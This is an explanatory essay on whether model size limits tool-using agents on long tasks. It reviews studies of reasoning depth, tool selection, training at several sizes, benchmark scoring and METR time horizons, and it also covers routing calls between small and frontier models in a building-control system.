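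William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that writing out intermediate steps removes this limit for many problems. Suppose a model has to say where a ball is after a long series of swaps among five cups. A fixed number of layers is enough for a series of any length if the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, because each note becomes input for the next pass. Under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, no fixed number is enough for every length if the model must answer at once.

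Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps models could do in one reply by giving them several words at once and asking for the total. They looked for the longest list each model added up correctly at least 80% of the time. When answering without thinking, none of Qwen3-32B, Gemma3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 met that threshold beyond six words. DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, did not meet it at four.

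DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. The two models are the same size, so parameter count can't explain the difference. Thinking may not explain all of it, because R1 also had further training. Prompting models to reason step by step generally lengthened the lists they could handle, but models trained to think did better still.

Among the thinking models, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Their sizes are unpublished, so these results don't show whether larger models can do more steps. If accuracy per step is constant, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps, and its 50% horizon would be about three times as long as its 80% horizon.

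In theory, a fixed number of layers can add up a list without thinking, by adding all the numbers in parallel, so the low scores without thinking may reflect what the models have learned rather than a hard limit. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, for which a fixed number of layers is probably not enough. Without thinking, no model could multiply even two matrices, and thinking again helped substantially. But a chain of two is too short to reveal a limit that appears only as chains grow. The models may have failed because one multiplication already involves many small calculations.

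Depth also limits an agent less when it makes one call per reply, because its earlier calls and their results stay in context and it gets new passes through the layers for every call. Too few layers could cause errors at a call that requires several deductions, such as the final one in Mia Li's booking, but would not make simple calls fail more often late in a sequence. When the running-sum task provides one word per turn, each reply needs only a look-up and an addition, yet larger models still stay accurate for more turns. Something other than depth probably contributes to that difference.

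### Fewer tools to choose from

If small models have trouble with long inputs, removing unnecessary tool descriptions should help them. *InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about data tables that agents could examine only through a fixed set of 100 tools for small jobs such as filtering rows and calculating averages. Easy questions were meant to take up to three calls and hard ones at least ten. The four strongest models averaged about 16 calls on the hard questions.

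To answer an easy question, the agent must find the highest water use per person recorded for Japan. To answer a hard one, it must remove countries with unusual groundwater figures, keep only those with below-median rainfall, and then calculate a ratio of two percentiles for 2018. Each filtering step creates a new file, whose name the agent must use in later calls.

For questions with a known solution, the researchers ran some models again with only the tools that this solution had used.

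| Model | Easy, all tools | Easy, needed tools | Hard, all tools | Hard, needed tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2 1B | 11.1% | 42.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| xLAM-2 3B | 46.1% | 56.0% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| Jamba 3B | 11.3% | 24.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.3% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93.7% | 87.6% | 58.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.5% | 90.1% | 77.7% | 70.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.3% | 92.0% | 79.4% | 79.2% |

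The small models did better on easy questions with a shorter tool list, while the larger ones mostly did better with all the tools. K and colleagues conclude that small models are more sensitive to long inputs. But removing tools also removes wrong choices and gives away part of the solution. Adding irrelevant text to the short tool list would show how much length matters by itself.

The selection of tools may also explain why the larger models did worse. The researchers kept only the tools from one solution to each question, so a model that would have solved it another way no longer could.

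The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of model size. It includes no small Qwen3 models, and the xLAM models had special training for tool calls. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which behaves like the larger models here, uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time.

On hard questions, the 1-billion-parameter model's score stayed near zero even with the short list, so a long tool list can't be its only problem on long sequences. Kamiński and colleagues also had agents search a full catalogue, and found that a harder choice of tools doesn't always hurt weak models more than strong ones.

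### One program instead of many calls

K and colleagues also let the models answer the same questions by writing a single Python program. This tests whether a small model can work out a solution when it doesn't have to carry it out call by call.

| Model | Easy, tool calls | Easy, program | Hard, tool calls | Hard, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.5% | 86.4% | 7.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.4% | 91.9% | 28.2% | 72.9% |
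| Qwen3-14B | 91.5% | 92.8% | 46.5% | 82.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.3% | 98.8% | 69.6% | 94.0% |

By writing a program, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 72.9% of the hard questions, slightly more than gpt-oss-120b answered with tool calls. The smaller model was therefore large enough to work out most of the solutions. The comparison somewhat favours programs, because the models saw five sample rows before writing their programs. The researchers also kept only questions on which at least four of five strong models had written programs that ran and gave the same answer.

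Switching to tool calls widened the gap between the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models on hard questions from 10 points to 18. But it multiplied the logarithm of each model's success rate by the same factor, about four, so by the measure used for the constant-accuracy baseline, it hurt both models equally. Across the nine general-purpose models in the study, this factor was lowest for the smallest (1.5) and highest for the largest (5.9), so these results don't suggest that tool calls are especially hard for small models.

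gpt-oss-120b still failed about a quarter of the hard questions when the researchers gave it a correct program and five sample rows as a hint but required it to use tool calls. The hint raised its success rate only from 69.6% to 74.9%. Some of the remaining questions may be impossible with these tools, since 15% of them were solved by neither gpt-oss-120b nor Qwen3-Next-80B, even with hints. The researchers did not report the result of giving hints to a small model, which would show whether it struggles more with planning or with carrying out a plan.

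To test how well models deal with an unexpected problem, the researchers slightly altered column names in the questions, for example by replacing an underscore with a space, so that a call could fail until the agent looked up the correct name. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters lost 21% to 25% of their successes on hard questions, so size made little difference among them. The two gpt-oss models lost 11% to 12% of theirs.

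### The same training at several sizes

Training several sizes on the same examples is a better test of capacity than training only a small model. In *UniToolCall*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 20,000 examples of tool use. The models then had to choose from 20 candidate tools. The scores below count a task as correct if the model named exactly the right tools, whatever arguments it supplied.

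| Parameters | One call, before | One call, after | Several calls, before | Several calls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 56.3% | 69.4% | 0.8% | 50.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 52.3% | 68.9% | 19.6% | 49.7% |
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 68.8% | 38.4% | 50.3% |
| 8 billion | 67.6% | 93.4% | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| 14 billion | 73.9% | 93.3% | 65.6% | 67.8% |

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model led the 0.6-billion-parameter model by almost 38 points on tasks with several calls. After training, they tied. Size was therefore not why the smaller model originally scored lower on these tasks.

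On single calls, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models did far better after training than the three smaller ones. Size probably doesn't explain this gap, because the same training brought Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) to 95.5% and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) to 89.4%. On tasks that needed several calls, those two models scored only about 21%, as did Qwen3-8B. When Qwen3-8B failed such a task, it still named almost half of the tools correctly on average. It may often have stopped after the first of two calls, but other errors could produce the same result.

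Training Qwen3-8B on the full set of 390,000 examples removed this weakness. The model then scored 80.7% on several calls, well above the untrained Qwen3-32B (64.0%) and close to Claude 4.6 Sonnet (83.3%). Claude's lead was larger, at 74.1% to 66.6%, on the share of calls with both correct names and correct arguments.

But these results are weak evidence about long sequences. Of the Berkeley leaderboard tasks with several calls, 141 had independent calls and only three were purely sequential. The conversation tests were harder. In a sample of 30 conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model got everything right through the second turn in 50% after training, up from 3.3% before. On the full conversation test, the trained model still made at least one error in every conversation.

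*Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon, 2026) reports similarly small differences between model sizes after training. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to split a request into parts and, for each part, search a catalogue of 1,419 tools and select one. A run succeeded only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools.

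The trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters succeeded on 37.6%, 40.3% and 41.5% of requests. Llama-4-Maverick, with 402 billion parameters, succeeded on 30.6% with the best of four prompting methods. But the small models could learn which tools the benchmark counted as necessary from thousands of training examples, while Maverick had only a few examples in its prompt. The method also assumes that no part of a request needs another part's result, so the test doesn't cover dependent calls.

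### Training on long conversations

In a test that more closely resembled a long sequence of tool calls, training helped most in the longest conversations. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B for shopping and payment tasks at PayPal. Language models simulated the customer and the tools, and another model judged whether the agent had reached the customer's goal. The researchers trained the agent on GPT-5's successful runs in 157 scenarios and tested it on 51 others.

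| Length of conversation | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 turns | 74.8% | 82.4% | 7.7 |
| 3–4 turns | 69.5% | 85.4% | 15.9 |
| 5 or more turns | 42.8% | 69.4% | 26.7 |

If training had only made every step slightly more reliable, it would have divided the logarithm of the success rate by the same factor at every conversation length. The factor was 1.5 for short conversations and 2.3 for medium and long ones, so training seems to have helped extra with longer conversations.

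The groups may not contain the same tasks before and after training, though. If the mix of lengths had stayed the same, the trained model's overall score would be about 80%, but Chuang and colleagues report 77.3%, so the mix probably changed. The longest group is also only a quarter of the test, equivalent to about 13 scenarios.

Overall, training raised the model from 65.6% to 77.3%, past the untrained Qwen3-235B at 71.5%. The gain depended on the quality of the examples. Training on the model's own successful runs brought it only to 67.1%, while examples from Qwen3-235B brought it to 70.9%, close to that model's own score. GPT-5 scored 85.8% at its highest reasoning setting. Since GPT-5 models also ran the simulation and judged the results, copying GPT-5's style may have raised the trained model's score somewhat.

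Training on example conversations can also make a small model worse. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on 700 single-turn examples and another on 700 multi-turn examples. On the Berkeley leaderboard's conversations, the original model scored 22.7%, the copy trained on single-turn examples scored 20.2%, and the copy trained on multi-turn examples scored 15.9%. The researchers suspect that the multi-turn examples contained errors that accumulated from turn to turn. If a small model fails to improve after training, the cause may therefore be poor examples rather than too little capacity.

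The same model reached 39.4% after training with carefully selected multi-turn examples and reinforcement learning. Without training, it reached 37.2% when the researchers added a few instructions about conversations to its prompt. If the trained model also used that prompt, training added only about 2 points. The new prompt closed almost two thirds of the original gap to Qwen3-235B, which scored 45.4% on the official leaderboard, though the larger model might also have improved with better instructions.

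### Whether training carries over

Training for one kind of tool use sometimes helps with another. Liang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B without any of the tools in their test, and it did as well as a version whose training may have included them. Zhou and colleagues report that their trained models also select tools from four other collections without further training. After reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues' Qwen3-4B model improved from 65.4% to 77.5% on ACEBench, a different test of tool use.

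These results don't show that training carries over to long sequences, and the scores of two models trained specifically for tool calls suggest that it may not. On InData's easy questions, Llama-xLAM-2-8B scored 69.4% and Qwen3-8B scored 69.8%. On the hard questions, Llama-xLAM-2-8B fell to 9.8%, while Qwen3-8B scored 46.7%. ToolACE-8B, which had done well on the Berkeley leaderboard, scored 2.9%.

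These three models each have about 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain the gap of 37 to 44 points between them. The comparison doesn't measure exactly how much performance falls with length, because Qwen3-8B did worse on easy questions than on medium ones and much worse than Qwen3-4B. Something unrelated to difficulty may have lowered its score on the easy questions.

### Changing prompts, step limits and thinking

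An agent may also fail because it doesn't follow the harness's rules for finishing a task. Karmakar and Chatterjee tried four changes on AgentFloor, their test with six levels of difficulty, without altering any model's parameters.

In one test, five models were given an explicit one-sentence instruction to submit their decision by calling `submit_decision`. On the purchasing task, Ministral-3 with 8 billion parameters went from no successes in five runs to five. It had already been making the right calls but had written its decision as ordinary text. The instruction did not help gemma4:26b, Qwen3-32B, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini, which failed before they had a correct decision to submit. Because purchasing is one of the five planning tasks, the instruction could raise Ministral-3's planning score, which was already above GPT-5's, by as much as 20 points.

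With twice the step limit, GPT-5 succeeded in four of nine runs on the purchasing task, up from one in nine, though with so few runs the gain could be chance. The higher limit made no difference on the other nine tasks at the two hardest levels, because GPT-5 never used the extra steps.

With thinking on, Qwen3 models with 8 billion, 14 billion and 32 billion parameters succeeded on 64%, 84% and 72% of two-call chains. Turning thinking off lowered the two smaller models' scores by 9 and 12 points, to about 55% and 72%, but raised the largest model's by 12, to about 84%. Whether the largest model scores highest therefore depends on the thinking setting, which is separate from parameter count.

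Karmakar and Chatterjee infer from the logs that the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models needed thinking to connect the calls, while the 32-billion-parameter model reached its output limit and stopped early. This fits the idea that small models gain more from writing out intermediate steps. But each effect is smaller than the 20 points that one task is worth, and thinking barely changed results at the other levels.

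The fourth change was a prompt to plan, then act, then submit. Scores fell for all four models that received it, by 5 points for gemma4:26b, 6 for Qwen3-32B, 14 for Nemotron-3-Nano and 33 for Ministral-3. Ministral-3 followed an instruction not to call tools during planning, but then wrote an answer without acting. A researcher who tested only this prompt might have concluded that Ministral-3, with 8 billion parameters, was too small to plan, even though the explicit instruction to submit had made it succeed on one of the planning tasks.

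### Which explanations survive

Unsuitable training is the best-supported cause of small models' failures. It explains how models of the same size can differ by 40 points on long tasks, and how a model with suitable training can outperform one without it that has almost eight times as many parameters. But in the studies that found this, the larger models did not receive the same training, which might have restored their lead.

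Limited depth plausibly explains why models need to think before a complicated call. Small models can think too, so their depth isn't necessarily a permanent limit, although thinking takes time and uses up context. Limited depth doesn't explain errors on simple calls late in a sequence.

The evidence on long inputs more strongly supports size as the limit. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum tests, larger models kept more of their accuracy when the earlier sums contained no errors. This is better evidence than the experiment with fewer tools because it compares sizes within a model family and leaves the available choices unchanged. Redundant circuits could also contribute to the larger models' advantage, but voting imitated them too poorly to test this.

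Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that training models on the task might change their results. Someone could train Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B equally on short running sums, then compare them on longer ones. If the gap closed, parameter count would not explain the original difference in horizons. Testing both models on another repetitive task would show whether the smaller one had become more reliable in general or had only learned to keep a running sum.

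## Reading a scaling trend in a benchmark of tool-using agents

Until somebody trains models of several sizes in the same way and compares them on long tasks, most evidence about size will come from charts that plot agents' scores against parameter count or release date. The slope of these charts depends on the models, but also on how the test counts success and what besides size changed from one model to the next.

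### A steady improvement that looks like a jump

Suppose a developer releases four sizes of a model, and each size makes half as many errors per step as the next smaller one. The table gives their scores under the constant-accuracy baseline, pⁿ.

| Model | 1 step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 80% | 1% | 0% | 3.1 steps |
| Second | 90% | 12% | 0% | 6.6 steps |
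| Third | 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 13.5 steps |
| Largest | 97.5% | 60% | 8% | 27.4 steps |

The horizon roughly doubles with each increase in model size, with no sudden jump, but the trend looks different on each test. On the one-step test, the gains shrink from 10 points to 5 and then 2.5, so the curve seems to be levelling off. On the 20-step test, the smallest model can hardly do the task and the largest usually can, which looks like a sudden ability. On the 100-step test, only the largest model seems to have the ability at all.

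In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues gave the name "emergent abilities" to abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps in performance come from the scoring. If an answer counts only when every piece is right, a small, steady gain per piece produces a sharp rise in the score. When they tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic, accuracy on whole answers jumped as the models got larger, but the number of corrections needed per answer fell smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

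Wei replied that people want the exact answer to a sum, so a smoother measure may miss what matters. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues raised a different objection in 2024. They plotted scores against training loss, which measures how well each model predicted text in training. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even under smooth scoring. So although all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump, it doesn't explain all of them.

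A researcher can measure step accuracy at each model size and use it to calculate the expected 20-step scores. If the calculated curve matches the measured one, the researcher doesn't need to assume that the larger models have a new ability. If the largest model scores much higher than calculated, it may be correcting errors that smaller models leave in place.

A user may still care mostly about the all-or-nothing score. Mia Li has no use for a flight on the wrong day, even if three of the four calls were right. A company whose jobs take 20 calls could perhaps use an agent that completes 60% of those jobs, with a person checking the results, but could do little with one that completes 12%. Step accuracy is more useful for forecasting, because it improves while the score on long tasks is still near zero.

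### What one point stands for

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that are good for practising how to read a scaling trend. They come from ThinkingBox-Bench, which has 507 tasks at simulated companies in retail, travel, car insurance, banking and consulting. The agent talks to a simulated user, follows a policy of up to 3,684 words and changes the company's records. The scorer, like τ-bench's, checks these records, so a run can fail even if the transcript looks like a success. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an agent tells a hotel guest that it has added a request for a quiet room, but the run fails because the list of requests on the booking is still empty.

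Each model attempted every task 20 times. The table lists the open-weight models by total size, with the standard error of each score.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 9 billion | 5.7% ± 0.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 51.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 4.7% ± 0.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 33.2% ± 1.5 |
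| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 43.3% ± 1.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 57.4% ± 1.6 |

One point here equals about 101 of a model's 10,140 runs, which is the same as completing five tasks on every run. This scale is finer than AgentFloor's, where one task was worth 20 points of its level's score.

Models can lose points for reasons other than the length of a task. Retail and insurance tasks take nearly the same number of actions on average (4.4 and 4.7), but the 14 models that Li and colleagues tested without further training averaged 58.8% on retail and 33.2% on insurance. Travel tasks take 8.8 actions, twice as many as retail tasks, and the models averaged 39.6% on them. Across these three kinds of task, the average score does not fall steadily as the number of actions rises.

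### Floors and ceilings

Mistral-Large-3 has 75 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-9B, but their overall scores are one point apart. On retail, the easiest domain, the smaller model leads by 19.9% to 11.3%, with standard errors of about two points each, so it is probably better there. On banking tasks both score 1.15%, which is too low to show which model is better. Strict scoring can also hide large improvements by keeping scores near zero. For example, Liang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model still got no conversation entirely right after training.

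A benchmark's floor can be above zero. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 116 requests to control devices in a home or an office. The right response to 39 of them was to do nothing, because the building lacked the device. Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters returned an empty list of actions every time, so it scored 33.6%. A reader who assumed the floor was zero would wrongly conclude that the model had a third of the ability it needed.

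Scores near a test's maximum hide differences among the stronger models. On one of the same study's easier tests, seven of the nine models got between 25 and 27 of the 28 requests right. If Claude Sonnet 5 were much better than Gemma 4 at this kind of request, their scores would show little of the difference.

### How many tasks, and how many models

Claude Opus 5 has the highest ThinkingBox score, 66.5%, and GPT-5.4 follows with 65.4%. The standard errors are 1.9 and 1.6 points, so Li and colleagues treat the two scores as compatible.

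Repeating the tasks did little to reduce those standard errors. Opus 5's standard error would have been about 2.1 points with one attempt per task, and it was 1.9 points with 20. Most of the uncertainty comes from which 507 tasks are in the benchmark, and only adding more tasks would reduce it.

Repeating the benchmark helps with a different source of error, random variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that single-run scores vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported gain of two or three points may be noise.

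The table includes only six open-weight models, which is too few to establish a clear trend here, however many runs each score is based on. The rank correlation between score and total size is 0.54, which is far from significant with six models. The 27-billion-parameter model is a large exception to the size order, since it beats three models with at least 25 times as many parameters.

### Size, date and training

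Release dates explain the scores in the table at least as well as size does. The two lowest scores belong to Mistral-Large-3, released in December 2025, and the Qwen3.5 family, which began in February 2026. The two highest belong to Kimi-K3, from July, and Qwen3.8-27B, from August. Charting the scores against release date, without parameter counts, would show a convincing upward trend.

Models with the same number of parameters can score very differently. In the scores Microsoft published in August, Qwen3.6-27B averaged 32.9% and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.7%. Li and colleagues then trained the newer model further by reinforcement learning in their simulated companies, which raised its score to 60.8%, above that of Kimi-K3, which did not have this extra training. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the environment. They also trained Qwen3.5-9B, by a lighter method, and its score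 rose only to 13.3%. Nine billion parameters may be too few for these tasks, but the lighter training or the older starting model would explain the low score equally well.

Li and colleagues rightly conclude that size alone does not explain the ranking. Size could still have quite a large effect that is hard to see in a table that mixes models from different developers and generations. Apple's tests of five Qwen3.5 models in one harness avoid that problem.

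### Harness and thinking budget

Even scores from the same benchmark may not be comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 37.9% on ThinkingBox in August but 32.1% in the later paper, and its score on insurance tasks fell from 14.7% to 8.3%. Both tables use 507 tasks with 20 attempts each, so chance should rarely move an average by more than about 1.5 points, and something in the set-up probably changed. GPT-5.4's average is the same in both tables, so taking one model's score from each table would give a gap of the wrong size.

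The problem is worse across benchmarks. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework* (2026) points out that researchers almost always build agent benchmarks inside their own frameworks, so each score reflects the framework as well as the model. The machine running the test can also affect the score. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes two colleagues who run the same test on their own computers and get different results.

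The thinking budget is a harness setting, and turning thinking off reversed the order of two Qwen3 models on AgentFloor's two-call chains. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a large comparison in which higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. A chart that shows the frontier model at its highest setting and the small model at its default therefore mixes the effects of the settings with the differences between the models. It is hard to guess which model this favors.

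### A changed mix of tasks

A benchmark's overall score depends on how much weight each kind of task gets. Opus 5 beats GPT-5.4 in four of ThinkingBox's five domains but trails by 18 points on travel. If the benchmark had twice as many travel tasks, with the same success rates, GPT-5.4 would lead by about two points overall. The Berkeley leaderboard made a larger change to its weights when it gave web search and memory 40% of its score.

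Trends over time are especially vulnerable to changes in the benchmark, because organisations revise their tests as models improve. In January, METR replaced the task suite it uses to estimate time horizons. According to METR (2026), the change lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to theirs therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 for one version and 3.6 for the other, although none of the models had changed. A trend that combined old scores for old models with new scores for new ones would have included some of the effect of changing the tasks.

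### One success or twenty

Because ThinkingBox repeats its attempts, it can rank the same models in three ways. The table's last column shows pass^20, and the table uses the August scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6.

| Model | At least one success in 20 | Single attempt | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 65.4% | 25.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | – | 57.4% | 17.6% |
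| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.0% | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.2% | 37.7% | 3.2% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 score the same on a single attempt but differ by 22 points on twenty attempts. Opus 5's successes come mostly from tasks it nearly always gets right, while GPT-5.4's are spread across more tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 128 tasks every time, never completed 45, and completed the other 334 only some of the time.

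The choice of measure also affects whether 27 billion parameters seem nearly sufficient or far too few. Qwen3.8-27B trails GPT-5.4 by less than two points if one success in 20 attempts is enough, and by about 14 points on a single attempt. When all 20 attempts must succeed, the gap is again about 14 points, but GPT-5.4 completes more than twice as many tasks as Qwen3.8-27B.

Counting a task as solved if at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is the right measure when a program can recognise the successful attempt and discard the rest, as with code that has to pass a set of tests. It is misleading for refunds and bookings, where failed attempts also change records. For these jobs, the single-attempt success rate predicts how many the agent will complete on average, and pass^20, which requires all 20 attempts to succeed, shows how many kinds of job the company could leave to the agent without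 supervision.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known chart of agents' progress plots METR's time horizons against release dates. These horizons measure the length of tasks by the time a human expert would need to complete them. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the agent attempts each one six times.

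The horizon is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon is also not a number of steps. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. By that standard, a very long running sum probably doesn't count as a long task either. METR also notes that agents often take fewer actions than people, for instance by writing a program in one go.

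Measured horizons have risen quickly. In January 2026 the longest was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By March, Opus 4.6 had an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do nearly every task in the suite. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

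In November, METR published a new version with longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress is slower on work that calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

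Time horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, as Ord first proposed, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would correspond to about 13 hours at 80% and 35 minutes at 99%. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length almost two years after the 50% horizon did. These figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

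Equal distances on the chart's vertical axis also don't represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rapid rise between 2 and 30 minutes needn't mean that models were improving faster.

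The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, but none of the variations tested changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated horizons more for recent models than for earlier ones, which lowered some horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop matters when comparing two models, but it is less than a third of one doubling.

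It is less certain that the values carry over to other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success on METR's scale, estimated from a general index of ability, with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that horizons differ greatly between fields.

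The chart is evidence of how fast the best available agents improve, but not of how much model size contributes, mainly because each point is a different frontier model. The model's size is usually secret, and its training data, reinforcement learning and use of thinking have all changed since the previous one. METR also picks a suitable harness for each model and adjusts it to remove spurious failures. This is a sensible way to find out what each model can do, but it means the harness improves along the trend too. Frontier models may even have shrunk for part of the period, if Epoch AI's rough estimates are right.

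### Which calls can go to a small model

A company that builds an agent can send easy calls to a small model and hard ones to a frontier model. Kasnesis and colleagues examined this choice in Wactorz, an open-source system that runs devices in real buildings. Some of Wactorz's model calls sort the user's request into a broad category or pick a type of action. Another turns an instruction such as "turn off the TV" into commands for particular devices. For requests like "when the door opens, turn on the lights", the system calls a model to plan a set of small programs and then to write their code.

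The researchers tested each kind of call separately, on 280 cases. Gemma 4 26B, which uses only about 4 billion parameters at a time, was the best all-round model they ran on their own hardware.

| Kind of call | Cases | Qwen3.5 4B | Gemma 4 26B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Share of Sonnet's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the request | 36 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 80.6% | 94.4% | 0.5% |
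| Pick the action type | 28 | 92.9% | 96.4% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 0.5% |
| Control devices | 116 | 50.9% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 99.1% | 81% |
| Plan programs | 50 | 52.0% | 88.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% | 14% |
| Write code | 50 | 38.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% | 100% | 3.5% |

Device control accounts for most of the cost because its prompt lists every device in the building, about 28,000 tokens on average. Gemma has more trouble with code than with device control. Sending only planning and code to Sonnet, and everything else to the best local model for each kind of call, would cut the cost by 82% and lower average accuracy from 95.4% to 93.9%.

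In a case-by-case comparison, Gemma differed significantly from Sonnet only on code calls, where Sonnet alone was right in ten cases and Gemma alone in none. For device control, Sonnet alone was right in five cases and Gemma alone in none, which just misses significance (p = 0.06). Wactorz usually makes one device-control call per request, so Gemma would fail on about four more requests in a hundred than Sonnet. If an agent had to make ten such calls in a row, the same accuracies would compound to 59% for Gemma and 92% for Sonnet, so a gap too small to establish on single calls can determine which model is usable for a sequence.

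The kind of error matters as much as the rate. In a house with electronic locks, for example, a model that acts when it shouldn't causes different problems from one that fails to act when it should. Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller version of Gemma 4, scored 56.0% on device control and Qwen3.5 4B scored 50.9%, but they made opposite errors. Gemma 4 E2B acted on 87% of the requests for devices that the building did not have. Qwen returned no action for 56 of the 77 requests it should have carried out.

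Kasnesis and colleagues then ran the whole system on real devices in three configurations. One person, who knew which configuration was running, judged 46 requests in each.

| Configuration | Direct requests | Requests that need programs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on Sonnet | 25 of 26 | 15 of 20 | $2.47 |
| Planning and code on Sonnet | 24 of 26 | 15 of 20 | $0.70 |
| Everything local | 24 of 26 | 12 of 20 | $0 |

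Sonnet scored 100% on code and 84% on plans, but when it handled every step, a quarter of the requests that needed programs failed. Much of this is because each request must pass through sorting, planning and code, and the success rates multiply. If errors were independent, these requests would succeed 79% of the time with Sonnet's scores and 65% with Gemma's. The measured rates were 75% and 60%.

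The agreement is partly luck, because the live system differed from the separate tests. Some requests matched a ready-made recipe and never reached the code-writing call. A few failures had nothing to do with the model. For example, one of the framework's functions always returned an empty record, so a correct program that counted events would always return zero. The tests also gave the planning and code calls shortened prompts and well-formed inputs, while in the live system an early mistake can misroute a request. With Sonnet sorting the requests, the system classified "in two minutes turn off the livingroom lights" as conversation and did nothing. Both configurations that used a local model for sorting got it right.

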